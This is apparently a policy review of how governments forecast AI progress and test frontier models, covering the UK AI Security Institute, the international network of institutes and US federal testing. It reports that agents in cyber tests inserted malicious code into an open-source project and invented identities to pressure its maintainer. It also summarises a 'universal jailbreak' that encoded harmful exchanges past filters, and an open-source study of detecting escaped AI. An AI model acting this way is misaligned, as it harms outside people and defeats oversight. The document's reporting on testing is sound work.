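Incident databases collect reports, mostly from the news, of harm caused by AI systems after release. They cost little to run and can alert officials to problems testers had not thought of. The OECD's monitor counts media reports on subjects such as fraud, cyberattacks and child safety. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (Xavier, 2026) sensibly treats these counts as an early warning of what the public will care about, not as a full measure of harm. A rise in reported incidents may mean that AI has become more dangerous, that more people are using it, or that more journalists are writing about it.

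Open-source intelligence involves piecing together publicly available traces. In *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) asked whether such methods could detect AI systems operating outside human control. They interviewed 14 specialists and rated 12 kinds of trace for how easy each is to collect and how much it would reveal. They rated incident databases as easy to use but only moderately informative.

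Conversations that users post online did better, scoring high on both counts. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, had already gathered hundreds of cases of deceptive or disobedient AI behaviour from such posts. The specialists were most confident in monitoring network traffic to the few cloud companies that run the most capable models, because an escaped agent would still need somewhere to run its model. However, those companies own most of that data.

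Bollinger and colleagues conclude that open sources are "complementary, not primary". Such sources can't reveal a loss of control in real time, and many of the best clues are in companies' private logs. Posted conversations are also unrepresentative, since people share the strangest ones and may have provoked them. The approach was untested when the paper came out in June 2026, because nobody had confirmed a real case to test it on.

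Publicly available data sometimes reveal a capability that developers are keeping from most users. In July 2026, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) pointed to a spike in newly disclosed software flaws after Claude Mythos Preview appeared, a sign that AI was finding them on a large scale.

### Horizon scanning

All these instruments answer questions that somebody has already thought to ask. Officials use horizon scanning, a systematic search for early signs of developments that may later need a policy response, to look for the others. Miles, Wakimoto and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Horizon Scanning for Infectious Diseases*, lay out the method for public health, and it transfers easily. A security ministry that wanted to scan for AI-driven threats to software might go through it like this:

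1. Set the scope. The team agrees on the subject, how many years ahead to look, and who will receive the results. It also decides whether to include "wild cards", which are unlikely events with large effects.
2. Collect signals. Staff pick sources that might show change early, such as research papers, vulnerability disclosures, criminal forums and job advertisements, and check them on a schedule.
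3. Filter. They remove duplicates and marketing, and look for a second source for anything surprising. A single odd reading is usually noise.
4. Rate what remains. Experts judge how likely each development is, how much it would matter and how soon it could arrive.
5. Report. Most findings go into a regular bulletin. Urgent ones need a faster route to a named official, which the team has to arrange in advance.

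Filtering is the step most likely to discard something valuable. Early signs are ambiguous almost by definition, so a team that insists on firm confirmation will report only what everybody knows, but it will soon lose its readers if it passes everything on. OpenAI's paper on how language models improve with scale was one of thousands of technical papers when it appeared in early 2020, but it would have been a good signal to keep.

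AI tools help most with the second and third steps, where they can read far more material than any team, summarise foreign-language sources and flag unusual patterns in data. Miles and colleagues think they add little to setting the scope, which means deciding what an organisation values. The tools' answers can also be unimaginative. In 2024 the researchers asked Microsoft's Copilot for early signs of a disease outbreak, then for signs that an outbreak would spread further, and got practically the same answer both times.

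Models have improved greatly since then. Large language models drafted most of the RAND review, while its human authors directed, checked and revised the text. But the weakness seems to persist where it matters most for scanning. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations in its November 2026 tests, its staff judged none of the designs useful. A ministry that scans for AI risks with a commercial model would also rely on a product from one of the companies it is supposed to watch.

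### Turning several opinions into one number

The fourth step calls for expert judgement. A meeting is a poor way to get it, because the first confident speaker tends to sway the others and junior people keep quiet. Structured expert elicitation is a set of procedures for collecting and combining probability judgements so that no one person dominates.

The oldest well-known procedure is Delphi, which RAND developed in the 1950s. Experts answer a questionnaire separately and anonymously. A facilitator sends back a summary of the answers and the reasons for them, and the experts may then revise their own. This repeats for two or more rounds, often until the answers settle. Because the panel never has to meet, Delphi works well for large or scattered groups. However, experts may move towards the middle answer simply because they have seen it.

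Researchers in Australia more recently developed IDEA, which stands for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate". Each expert first studies the question alone and gives the lowest and highest plausible values and a best guess. The facilitator shows everyone the anonymous results, and the group discusses why they differ. The experts don't have to agree, but the discussion lets them share evidence and notice when they have understood the question differently. Each expert then makes a second, private estimate, and the facilitator uses a formula to combine these.

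The formula used to combine experts' forecasts can change what a government does. Suppose five experts estimate the chance that a dangerous capability will appear within a year at 5%, 10%, 20%, 40% and 60%. The mean is 27% and the median, the middle answer, is 20%. A third option, the geometric mean of odds, gives about 21%. It converts each probability p into odds, p/(1 − p), which here are 0.053, 0.111, 0.25, 0.667 and 1.5. The fifth root of their product is 0.271, which converts back into a probability of 0.271/1.271, or about 21%.

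A safeguard might cost £1 billion and prevent £4 billion of damage if the capability appeared. It would be worth buying if the probability of the capability appearing were above one in four. The government should therefore buy it if it combines the experts' answers using the mean, but not if it combines the same answers using either of the other methods.

| Method | Original answers | Lowest answer is 0.1% instead of 5% | Highest answer is 95% instead of 60% |
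|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 27% | 26% | 34% |
| Median | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 21% | 11% | 31% |

The mean barely changes when the sceptic becomes nearly certain, while the geometric mean of odds falls by half. The median doesn't depend on how extreme the highest and lowest forecasts are, which limits the influence of an expert who is badly wrong but also of one who knows something the others don't. On past forecasting questions, the geometric mean of odds has often been somewhat more accurate than the plain mean. That is a fair reason to prefer it, provided that no expert is allowed to answer 0% or 100%, since a single such answer would determine the result.

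Officials should choose the formula and the threshold before they see the answers, or they will be tempted to pick whichever supports what they already wanted. They should also look at the spread of the answers, because discussing the question can matter more than the choice of formula. Suppose the experts at 40% and 60% had assumed that the AI would have a skilled human helper, and came down to 25% and 30% once the group had cleared this up. The mean would fall to 18%, and officials would not act under any of the methods.

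The 25% threshold needs as much justification as the probability. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, warns that governments may not be able to tell when they have lost the ability to restrain advanced AI, and therefore recommends caution. If waiting could permanently remove that ability, the calculation above understates the value of acting now, and the threshold should be lower than 25%. People who doubt that such a point of no return exists will see no reason to lower it.

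### How well experts have forecast AI

Forecasters have mostly underestimated AI progress. In 2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt commissioned predictions from professional forecasters. They expected the best model to score about 13% on MATH, a set of competition math problems, by June 2022, but the best model scored 50%.

The Forecasting Research Institute, an American non-profit, ran a much larger exercise from June to October 2022. The 169 participants in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament were 80 experts on AI and other global risks, and 89 "superforecasters", people with an outstanding record of forecasting world events. They made forecasts alone, then discussed them with others from their own group, then joined mixed teams, and finally read another team's arguments. The discussions did little to bring the two groups' views on AI closer together. The median superforecaster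 ended up with a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median AI expert ended up with 3%.

In 2025 the institute scored the forecasts that had come due. The two groups were about equally accurate overall, but both had underestimated AI progress. On four AI benchmarks, the superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and the experts 24.6%. The superforecasters' median forecast for when an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad was 2035, and the experts' was 2030, but it happened in July 2025. The superforecasters had put the chance of it happening by 2025 at 2.3%, and the experts at 8.6%.

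A government that had planned around the superforecasters' predictions would have prepared for AI progress far too late, even though superforecasters are very good at predicting elections and wars. However, four benchmarks are a small sample, and a single surprise about language models probably explains most of the errors. The scores also don't settle the argument about extinction, since accuracy on the short-range questions had no clear relation to people's views on long-range risk.

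Longer-range forecasts have also changed. Sarma and colleagues report that in surveys of AI researchers, the median date by which machines would outperform people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047 in a single year. The same respondents put the full automation of labour at 2116, which is hard to reconcile with the earlier date, and rewording a question could shift the result by 10 to 15 years. The surveys are therefore good evidence that opinion has shifted, but poor evidence of when AI will reach these milestones.

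Correcting for past caution is also difficult. In January 2026 the researcher Ajeya Cotra predicted that METR's longest time horizon would be 24 hours by the end of the year, with 15 and 40 hours as her 20th and 80th percentiles. About five weeks later METR put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. In early March, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) concluded that her forecast was much too low and guessed that the year would end above 100 hours. METR's November result of a working week is near the top of her January range and under half of her March guess, though it may not be comparable because the tasks had changed.

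Crowds can do well on narrow questions with a clear trend behind them. In April 2026, traders in Manifold's play-money betting market *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?* rated 170 to 175 the most likely range, at 28%. Epoch's record was 174 in November, so their forecast looks good.

The Forecasting Research Institute now also runs a standing panel, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which asks more than 300 computer scientists, economists, policy researchers and industry staff for new forecasts every month over three years, alongside superforecasters and members of the public. In the first results, from November 2025, the typical expert expected AI to assist with 18% of American working hours by 2030, up from about 4%, and gave the fastest of three progress scenarios a 23% chance. Most questions run to 2030 or beyond, so the accuracy of the forecasts is not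 yet known. The panel may be most useful to governments before then, because a sharp change in the monthly forecasts would itself be a warning.

### What governments have done with forecasts

Governments have collected more forecasts than they have used. Britain's intelligence assessors have run an internal forecasting platform, Cosmic Bazaar, since 2020, but there is no public record of it changing a decision on AI. Officials do quote trends. In April 2026, for example, British ministers told company boards how fast AI's abilities were doubling. METR's chart is also a key reference for the International AI Safety Report, according to foxphilip's *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*.

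For longer-range planning, governments have preferred scenarios. The British government's science office published five for 2030 in the autumn of 2023. The OECD's more recent set runs from a plateau to rapid acceleration, and the OECD said it couldn't rule out any of them or say how likely each was. Such scenarios help a ministry check whether a plan would survive several futures, but without probabilities they don't help a minister choose between plans that suit different ones.

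Sarma and colleagues explain well why policymakers neglect forecasts. A minister who hears that an event has a 20% chance still doesn't know whether she could change that. They recommend conditional questions, in which forecasters estimate how likely the event would be under each available policy.

In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biosecurity and biology about the risk of man-made epidemics that kill more than 100,000 people. The median expert put the annual risk at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI could match a team of top virologists on a difficult troubleshooting test. With controls on AI models and compulsory screening of orders for synthetic DNA, the estimate fell back to 0.4%. Ministers can use these estimates to judge roughly how much the controls would reduce the risk. Most of the experts expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030, but testing suggested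 that a model had already done so by April 2025, before the study came out.

Forecasts can be out of date before they are published, so governments need something that prompts them to look again. Sarma and colleagues want governments to name triggers in advance, such as an AI completing a software project of several weeks on its own. By METR's measure, the frontier was at about one week of work in November 2026, and at the current rate it would double to two weeks in under four months. By Naam's figures from inside OpenAI and Google, it was at minutes. If officials adopted this trigger without naming the test, the success rate and who reads the result, they could spend longer arguing about whether it had been met than the frontier takes to double.

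## 2023 to 2026: the UK's AI institute and the international network of institutes

A government that plans to act when an AI passes a particular test needs people who can run that test, and in early 2023 Britain had almost none. The government announced a taskforce with £100 million in funding that April, and Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, took charge of it in June. The science department had about 1,500 civil servants, but only one of them, Nitarshan Rajkumar, was a frontier AI researcher. He had paused his PhD to take the job.

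### Hiring people who could test models

Hogarth wanted the government to have its own researchers because companies would otherwise be "marking their own homework". By 7 September, 11 weeks after he arrived, he had recruited people who had worked at DeepMind, Microsoft and several AI safety non-profits, which is very quick for a civil service. The Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) put its team's combined experience at over 50 years, up from three at the start. Adding up years of experience is a flattering way to count, and the progress report was also advertising jobs. Yarin Gal, an Oxford professor, became research director and kept his university post, which probably made the job easier to accept.

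The taskforce also had an advisory board, which initially had seven members. Three were national security officials, including Anne Keast-Butler, head of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ. Two were AI researchers: Paul Christiano, formerly of OpenAI, and Yoshua Bengio, who went on to chair the International AI Safety Report. The other two were Helen Stokes-Lampard, a senior doctor, and Matt Clifford, an investor who was helping to prepare the government's AI summit.

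While its team grew, the taskforce relied on outside specialists for expertise that it would have needed a long time to build. ARC Evals, the non-profit that soon became METR, helped to assess risks just beyond the current frontier. The security company Trail of Bits worked on AI and cyberattacks, and two founders of the Collective Intelligence Project came on secondment to design tests of AI's social effects. ARC Evals had already tested models for OpenAI and Anthropic, so the government and the companies were drawing on the same small pool of people.

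In November 2023 the taskforce became the AI Safety Institute, which Prime Minister Rishi Sunak launched at the summit at Bletchley Park. Leading companies had loosely promised him early access to their models, but Politico reported in April 2024 that many had still not shared unreleased models. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said that companies were waiting for Britain and the United States to agree on common procedures. In May 2024 the institute announced an office in San Francisco, close to the firms whose cooperation it needed.

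The government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Technology secretary Peter Kyle told both houses that its work was linked to national security and protecting people from crime (UK Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025). The institute no longer covered algorithmic bias or freedom of speech. This annoyed people who thought AI was already causing harm in those areas, but it gave a small staff a clearer job.

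### What happens in a test

Companies give the institute models before release under voluntary agreements, and most of the detailed terms are confidential. Testers can get more access than paying customers. When the institute tested Claude Mythos 5 in the summer of 2026, it used a version without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general-release models, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Testers need such a version to find out what the model can do, because a refusal to help with a cyberattack is little evidence of whether the model could help. They also need the protected version to find out how easily a criminal could get past the safeguards.

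Specialists probe the models by hand, and staff run many of the tests with Inspect, a software framework that the institute released for anyone to use in May 2024. Several other national institutes and independent evaluators now use Inspect, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out, so a test written in one country can be rerun in another with fairly little work.

The computing power the institute uses in tests also limits what it finds, as it did in the April tests of Mythos Preview. In 2026 AI Security Institute researchers showed that raising the cap on an agent's computing power changes both how difficult a task it can solve and how fast the most advanced AI seems to be improving. A government that tests with little computing power may therefore think it has more time than it does.

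By July 2026 the institute had over 100 technical staff and had tested more than 30 advanced models, according to the annual report of its parent department, DSIT (2026). That is roughly one model a month since it opened. In 2025 it advertised technical jobs at about £65,000 to £145,000 a year, which is high for the civil service but modest for a frontier AI company.

The Budget of November 2026 provided £500 million for testing frontier AI, for cyber defences, and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils, on top of £200 million from the last Spending Review, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026). The government did not say how much of this would go to the institute, so the institute's current budget is harder to establish. Stan notes that Bloomberg has called it the best-funded state-backed AI body in the world.

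### From a test result to a decision

When the institute finds a weakness in a model, it tells the developer, who can fix it before release. AI minister Kanishka Narayan told Parliament in March 2026 that OpenAI, Anthropic and others had dealt with "a large number" of vulnerabilities in this way. Narayan (2026) added in *Artificial Intelligence* that the institute shares what it learns with government departments.

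In September 2025 Anthropic reported that British and American government testers had developed a "universal jailbreak", a method that gets a model to answer a wide range of forbidden requests. It encoded harmful exchanges so that the company's filters did not recognise them. Anthropic restructured its safeguards to deal with the whole class of weakness instead of blocking only that method. This is good evidence that the institute changes what companies do, and better than the minister's total, because the company explained both the problem and the remedy.

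Findings can reach the top of government through very few people. In 2023 Hogarth reported jointly to the prime minister and the technology secretary, and the taskforce's director, Ollie Ilott, had come from the prime minister's private office. Jade Leung later served as both the institute's chief technology officer and the prime minister's adviser on AI. Few scientific advisers are that close to a decision. But someone in both jobs is badly placed to tell a prime minister that the institute is wrong, and a connection that depends on one person is easily lost. Leung stepped back from both jobs at the end of September 2026 for personal reasons, and the government had not yet named a new adviser when the Cabinet Office announced the change in *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

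Two months later, on Sunday 29 November, the institute sent a warning letter to the prime minister, Andy Burnham. He read two passages to a parliamentary committee on Monday and published the whole letter that afternoon. The AI Security Institute (2026) told him that companies were using AI to build their next models and that this seemed to be speeding up development. It believed that AI's abilities could outgrow people's ability to oversee and control them, though it remained "highly uncertain". It also wrote that existing safety methods had "significant limitations" and that there was no reliable proof they would work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

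On the same Monday, Burnham announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair. The letter probably strengthened a decision he was already close to making. He had promised in September to put AI at the top of the agenda when Britain led the G20, and on the Saturday he had spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind. He told the committee that his intervention came from these conversations as well as from the institute, according to the transcript in Byrne (2026), *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*.

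The letter became public quickly because the prime minister wanted it to, whereas SAGE's early Covid-19 minutes took months to appear. But when the Business and Trade Committee (2026) asked in July to meet the institute for an inquiry on AI and the workforce, it had no confirmation until September. The institute then offered a date in the recess, when members would be away. If MPs can't question the testers, they have to trust the minister's account of the results.

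### The international network

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, ten countries and the EU agreed to connect their AI safety institutes. The network held its first meeting in San Francisco that November. Its ten founding members were Kenya and all the Seoul signatories except Germany and Italy.

| Member | Body | Known size or funding |
|---|---|---|
| Australia | AI Safety Institute, announced November 2025 | A$29.9 million over four years |
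| Canada | AI Safety Institute, November 2024 | C$50 million over five years |
| European Union | AI Office, May 2024 | Part of the European Commission |
| France | INESIA, January 2025 | Coordinates existing state bodies |
| Japan | AI Safety Institute, February 2024 | About 23 staff in its first year |
| Kenya | No institute when it joined | – |
| Singapore | A university centre, renamed in May 2024 | S$10 million a year |
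| South Korea | AI Safety Institute, November 2024 | At least 30 staff planned |
| United Kingdom | AI Security Institute, November 2023 | Over 100 technical staff |
| United States | Federal testing centre, November 2023 | $10 million allocated in March 2024 |

Australia joined the network a year before it announced an institute, so membership evidently did not require one. Few members could test a frontier model on the same scale as the UK. Most presumably value the network because they can borrow methods from the members that can.

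The network has tried to make such borrowing easier through joint tests, in which several institutes run the same evaluation and compare results. In the first, in late 2024, British, American and Singaporean staff tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. They measured its academic knowledge, its performance in several languages, and how often it made things up when asked to rely on a given text. The exercise was mainly a trial of the methods, and one lesson was that small differences in the set-up could change a model's score.

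Singapore led the second exercise, which tested how well models' safeguards work in different languages. Participants put more than 6,000 newly translated prompts to two open-weight models in ten languages, including French, Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu. The prompts covered privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and attempts to break the safeguards. The safeguards worked better in some languages than in others. The testers also had an AI model mark the answers and compared its marks with human reviews. The reliability of its marks also varied by language.

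In July 2025 the network tested AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps and use tools such as a web browser. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led on cybersecurity. The participants cared more about how to run such tests than about which model did best. An agent can fail a task because it lacks the skill, runs out of allowed steps or hits a fault in the testers' software, and the final score doesn't show which of these happened.

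These exercises are useful because they make it less likely that a technical setting will lead two governments to opposite conclusions about a model. But they don't provide early warning, since the first two used models that anyone could already download, and the full results of the second came out months after the testing.

In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, the members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. The new name accurately describes the network's joint tests. DSIT's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* says the name reflects long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. Britain and the United States had already dropped "safety" from the names of their own institutes that year.

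As coordinator, Britain helps shape the network's scientific work, but it can't compel a member to share a model or a result. Burnham offered the institute's expertise to other countries in November 2026 and said it would publish proposals for international standards before the next G20 meeting in Miami. Britain also works with countries outside the network, and signed a joint statement on AI safety and security with Germany in June 2026.

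No Chinese institution was among the ten members listed in December 2025, although China had signed the declaration at Bletchley Park two years earlier. In February 2025 Chinese organisations launched the China AI Safety and Development Association as their counterpart to the foreign institutes. It brings together existing bodies, such as Tsinghua University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, and has no large testing staff of its own, though some of its members do serious work on frontier risks.

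British testers can still examine Chinese models whose developers publish the weights. The AI Security Institute used two of them, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, to measure how far open-weight models trail the frontier on cyber tasks. It didn't need permission, but it could test them only after their public release. Cavanaugh and Camilleri think the institute could be an "honest broker" between the United States and China because it belongs to neither. So far, though, it has much closer ties to the United States.

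### Does access by consent limit the institute?

Critics object that an institute that can see models only with companies' consent will find only what the companies let it find, and will hesitate to publish anything that might lose it access to the next model. In a September 2026 letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), Chi Onwurah, who chairs the science committee, asked the government whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient.

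The institute's loss of access that month supports the first half of the objection. By 9 September, Anthropic had left the institute out of testing Mythos 5.1, the first time the company had done so with one of its models, according to *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026). On 22 September, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. The White House had reportedly asked both firms to withhold these models from the institute too, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026).

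This interruption probably lasted longer than the usual figure of 17 days. That figure runs from 24 September, when the White House request was first reported, to 11 October, when the administration was reported to have dropped it, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Counted from 9 September, the interruption may have left the institute without Mythos 5.1 for a month or more.

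American officials said they wanted to secure their own systems before partners received the models, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). That aim is reasonable when a model is good at finding security flaws, but it is less obvious why British testers had to wait. The United States made the request even though it belongs to the network that Britain coordinates.

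A British law might not have helped much. Parliament could require companies to submit a model before selling it in Britain, which would compel a firm that preferred not to cooperate. But Anthropic had offered Mythos 5.1 only to a group of American organisations, so there was no British sale to block. A company facing a British legal duty and a conflicting White House request might also have delayed its British launch.

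The institute has a better record on willingness to publish difficult findings. On 4 August 2026 it disclosed that AI agents had gone beyond the limits of its cyber tests. *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* (Dunton, 2026) reported that agents built on Anthropic and OpenAI models had tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and had invented online identities to pressure the project's maintainer. Anthropic later confirmed that in 9 of 43 runs Mythos 5 had taken unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations.

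The disclosure embarrassed two companies that the institute depends on. It also embarrassed the institute, because its staff had deliberately given the agents internet access, as they routinely did in cyber tests. They no longer do this by default. Anthropic published its own investigation in October. Eight months before the disclosure, the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* had said that no model in the institute's tests had shown harmful or spontaneous behaviour, but this was out of date by the summer.

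Some of the institute's research doesn't need early access to models. Its study of political persuasion, published in *Science* in December 2025, tested 19 language models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain. The techniques that made the models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate, a finding that AI companies would have had little reason to publicize.

Other parts of the record are harder to judge. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the first public summary of its two years of testing, the AI Security Institute said it had found ways around the safeguards of every system it tested. Getting around one model's safeguards took about 40 times as much expert effort as it did for another model released six months earlier, but the institute did not name either model in the summary, so customers could not use the finding to choose between them. Outsiders also can't check how many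 of the institute's private warnings companies have ignored, because the government reports only the fixes. There is no well-known case of the institute telling the public that a company had released a model against its advice.

People moving between the government and the companies it tests add to the doubt, because they make an arrangement based on goodwill look less independent than it may be. Matt Clifford, who had been vice-chair of the taskforce's advisory board, took a global lobbying role at Anthropic in 2026 while chairing ARIA, a public research funding agency. Onwurah called this a clear conflict of interest, though her complaint concerned ARIA and not the institute.

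Ministers reply that relying on companies' goodwill gets results. One told the House of Lords in June that the institute had been among "only a handful of organisations" with access to both Mythos and Fable before release, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Narayan set out the government's wider position in April, saying that regulators should deal with most AI systems at the point of use and that the institute exists to supply evidence. A company may well be more candid with a tester that can't fine it. The Anthropic redesign of 2025 is the sort of result this approach should produce.

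But candour cannot stop a company from releasing a model after it has been warned. According to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*, the MP Anneliese Dodds complained that pre-release testing had not stopped Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, from producing more than 3 million sexualised images. Her complaint is slightly unfair to the institute, which concentrates on security risks and has no power to block a release. It would be fairer to criticise any minister who cites the institute's testing as if it covered every kind of risk.

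Burnham now wants independent experts to be able to verify that developers are managing their risks, and has suggested that some could work inside the laboratories. Permanent inspectors would see models much earlier than testers who wait for a finished one. He asked the companies to cooperate with the institute on new standards, but did not announce a law requiring them to admit inspectors.

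## 2023 to 2026: federal AI testing in the United States

Most of the companies whose cooperation Burnham wants are American, and the US government has had its own testers for as long as Britain has. Companies voluntarily give them similar access to models, but they have far less money than Britain's testers. In 2026 they lost two directors and much of their freedom to publish, and the White House put security officials in charge of the main decisions about testing.

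### A small centre with good access

The Commerce Department created the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023 at President Joe Biden's direction, according to The Daily Signal. The institute is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency that develops technical standards and doesn't regulate companies. In 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give NIST access to their major new models before and after release. Those agreements didn't cover other frontier developers and had no provision for telling the public about the tests, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

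Donald Trump revoked Biden's main AI order on his first day back in office, but his administration kept the institute. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and promised that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards". FedScoop wrote that the center's main role looked more or less the same.

CAISI negotiates voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of risks to national security, chiefly cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. It also compares American models with foreign ones and checks the foreign ones for backdoors. Its mandate, set out in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, includes guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. This duty is awkward for a testing body because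 a foreign regulator might use a serious finding about an American model to justify new rules.

Fortune (2026) reported that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some on unreleased models. That month CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated its two 2024 agreements, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026) reports that developers may supply models with reduced or no safeguards.

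CAISI's regular budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts its 2026 funding at $15 million by including half of a two-year government loan, and says the British institute has almost six times as much money and over three times as many staff. CAISI still has excellent people, including Paul Christiano, who advised the British taskforce in 2023 and became CAISI's head of AI safety.

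The difference in resources may affect what each body finds. The safety documents released with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 listed several weaknesses that the British institute had found and none from CAISI. Companies choose what to put in those documents, so the documents are an imperfect record of either body's work.

### Testing Kimi K3

CAISI's joint evaluation of the Chinese model Kimi K3 with the British institute is a good example of its published work. Moonshot AI released the model on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. The two institutes published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July, so defenders had four days' warning before the date by which anyone would be able to download the model.

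The testers began with ExploitBench, a benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University. It contains 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and measures how far a model gets toward turning each one into a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32%, against 24% for GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model at cyber tasks in June. Kimi K3 never reached the most serious stage, where an attacker can run any code on the victim's machine. The strongest models reached that stage on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

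The testers then used the 32-step simulated corporate network that Mythos Preview had been the first to complete in April. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the strongest American models reached 28.5. Kimi K3 finished the whole attack in 1 of its 10 attempts, while the two best models finished it in 6 and 7.

The institutes accurately concluded that Kimi K3 was "significantly below" the frontier, but its one success may matter more to a defender. In April, the only model known to have completed this attack was one that Anthropic was keeping from the public. Fifteen weeks later, Kimi K3 had done it too, and it was about to become freely downloadable. The sample was also very small. One success in ten attempts is statistically compatible with a true success rate from below 1% to about 45%, a range that includes Mythos Preview's 3 in 10.

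To compare models across different tests, the institutes used a scale similar in principle to Epoch's index. A gain of 400 points multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten, so if one model solves a task half the time, a model 400 points higher should solve it 91% of the time. Kimi K3's place on the scale is uncertain because it depends on ExploitBench alone. The way the model was hosted limited which tests the institutes could run.

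### From Mythos to an executive order

Trump began his second term determined to keep government from interfering with the AI industry. In late April 2026, after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the White House's cyber office met technology companies and trade groups to discuss the security risks of such models. It was also considering a plan for the Pentagon to lead safety tests of AI used by federal, state and local governments, according to Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026).

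In May officials drafted an order that would have given agencies 90 days to test new models. Trump postponed it hours before the planned announcement, CyberScoop reported. On 2 June he signed Executive Order 14409, which cut the period to at most 30 days.

The order doesn't mention Mythos, so the evidence that Mythos prompted it comes from journalists. Cameron (2026) reported in *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance* that the release of Mythos partly inspired the earlier draft. The timing makes this plausible.

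Trump signed the order eight weeks after Anthropic's announcement and gave agencies another 60 days, until 1 August, to design the review. That deadline was nearly four months after the announcement. At METR's latest rate, the length of tasks that AI can complete doubles in slightly less time.

### What Executive Order 14409 covers

The order applies to "covered frontier models", a term it doesn't publicly define. Agencies must develop classified tests of advanced cyber capabilities and set a threshold, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models meet it. A model that was mediocre at hacking but could help someone make a pathogen would apparently not qualify.

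The text in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) sets out three voluntary steps:

1. A developer asks the government whether a model it is working on meets the threshold.
2. If it does, the developer gives the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
3. The developer and the government choose those partners together, with the aim of protecting critical infrastructure.

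The period ends when the first partners receive the model, which may be weeks or months before the public does, although news reports often described it as 30 days before release. The order sets no minimum, so a company could presumably give the NSA two days and still be taking part.

| Agency or official | Role in reviewing models |
|---|---|
| NSA | Helps design the tests and framework, and its director decides which models are covered |
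| Treasury | Helps design the tests and framework |
| CISA, the civilian cyber defence agency | Helps design the tests and framework, and advises on which models are covered |
| National cyber director and the president's science adviser | Advise on the design and on which models are covered |
| Commerce, through NIST | Advises on the design |

The order doesn't mention CAISI. CAISI's parent agency has a say in how the tests work, but the NSA director doesn't have to consult it about a particular model. CISA, which does have a role, has lost a third of its workforce and almost all its senior career officials under Trump, according to the Brennan Center.

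The order also directed the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse within 30 days, where government and industry would coordinate finding software flaws and distributing fixes. This may be the order's most useful part, because it gives officials a way to act on warnings. But the order relies on existing budgets, and the Treasury had not specifically requested money for the clearinghouse for the 2027 financial year.

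The order does not let the government block a release, and it explicitly rules out using the review to create a compulsory licence, permit or clearance for new models. If the NSA found a model alarming, it could share its assessment with the developer and try persuasion. The Congressional Research Service warned that developers might decline to take part, that the definition might be too narrow, and that the review might be too short to reveal some risks.

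### The export ban ten days later

The government soon showed that it could stop a model by other means. On 12 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told White House officials that researchers had got past the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable 5. Trump's team quickly imposed export restrictions, and Anthropic said it could comply only by cutting off every user of Fable 5 and the more advanced Mythos 5, Sy and Hudgins reported for PBS.

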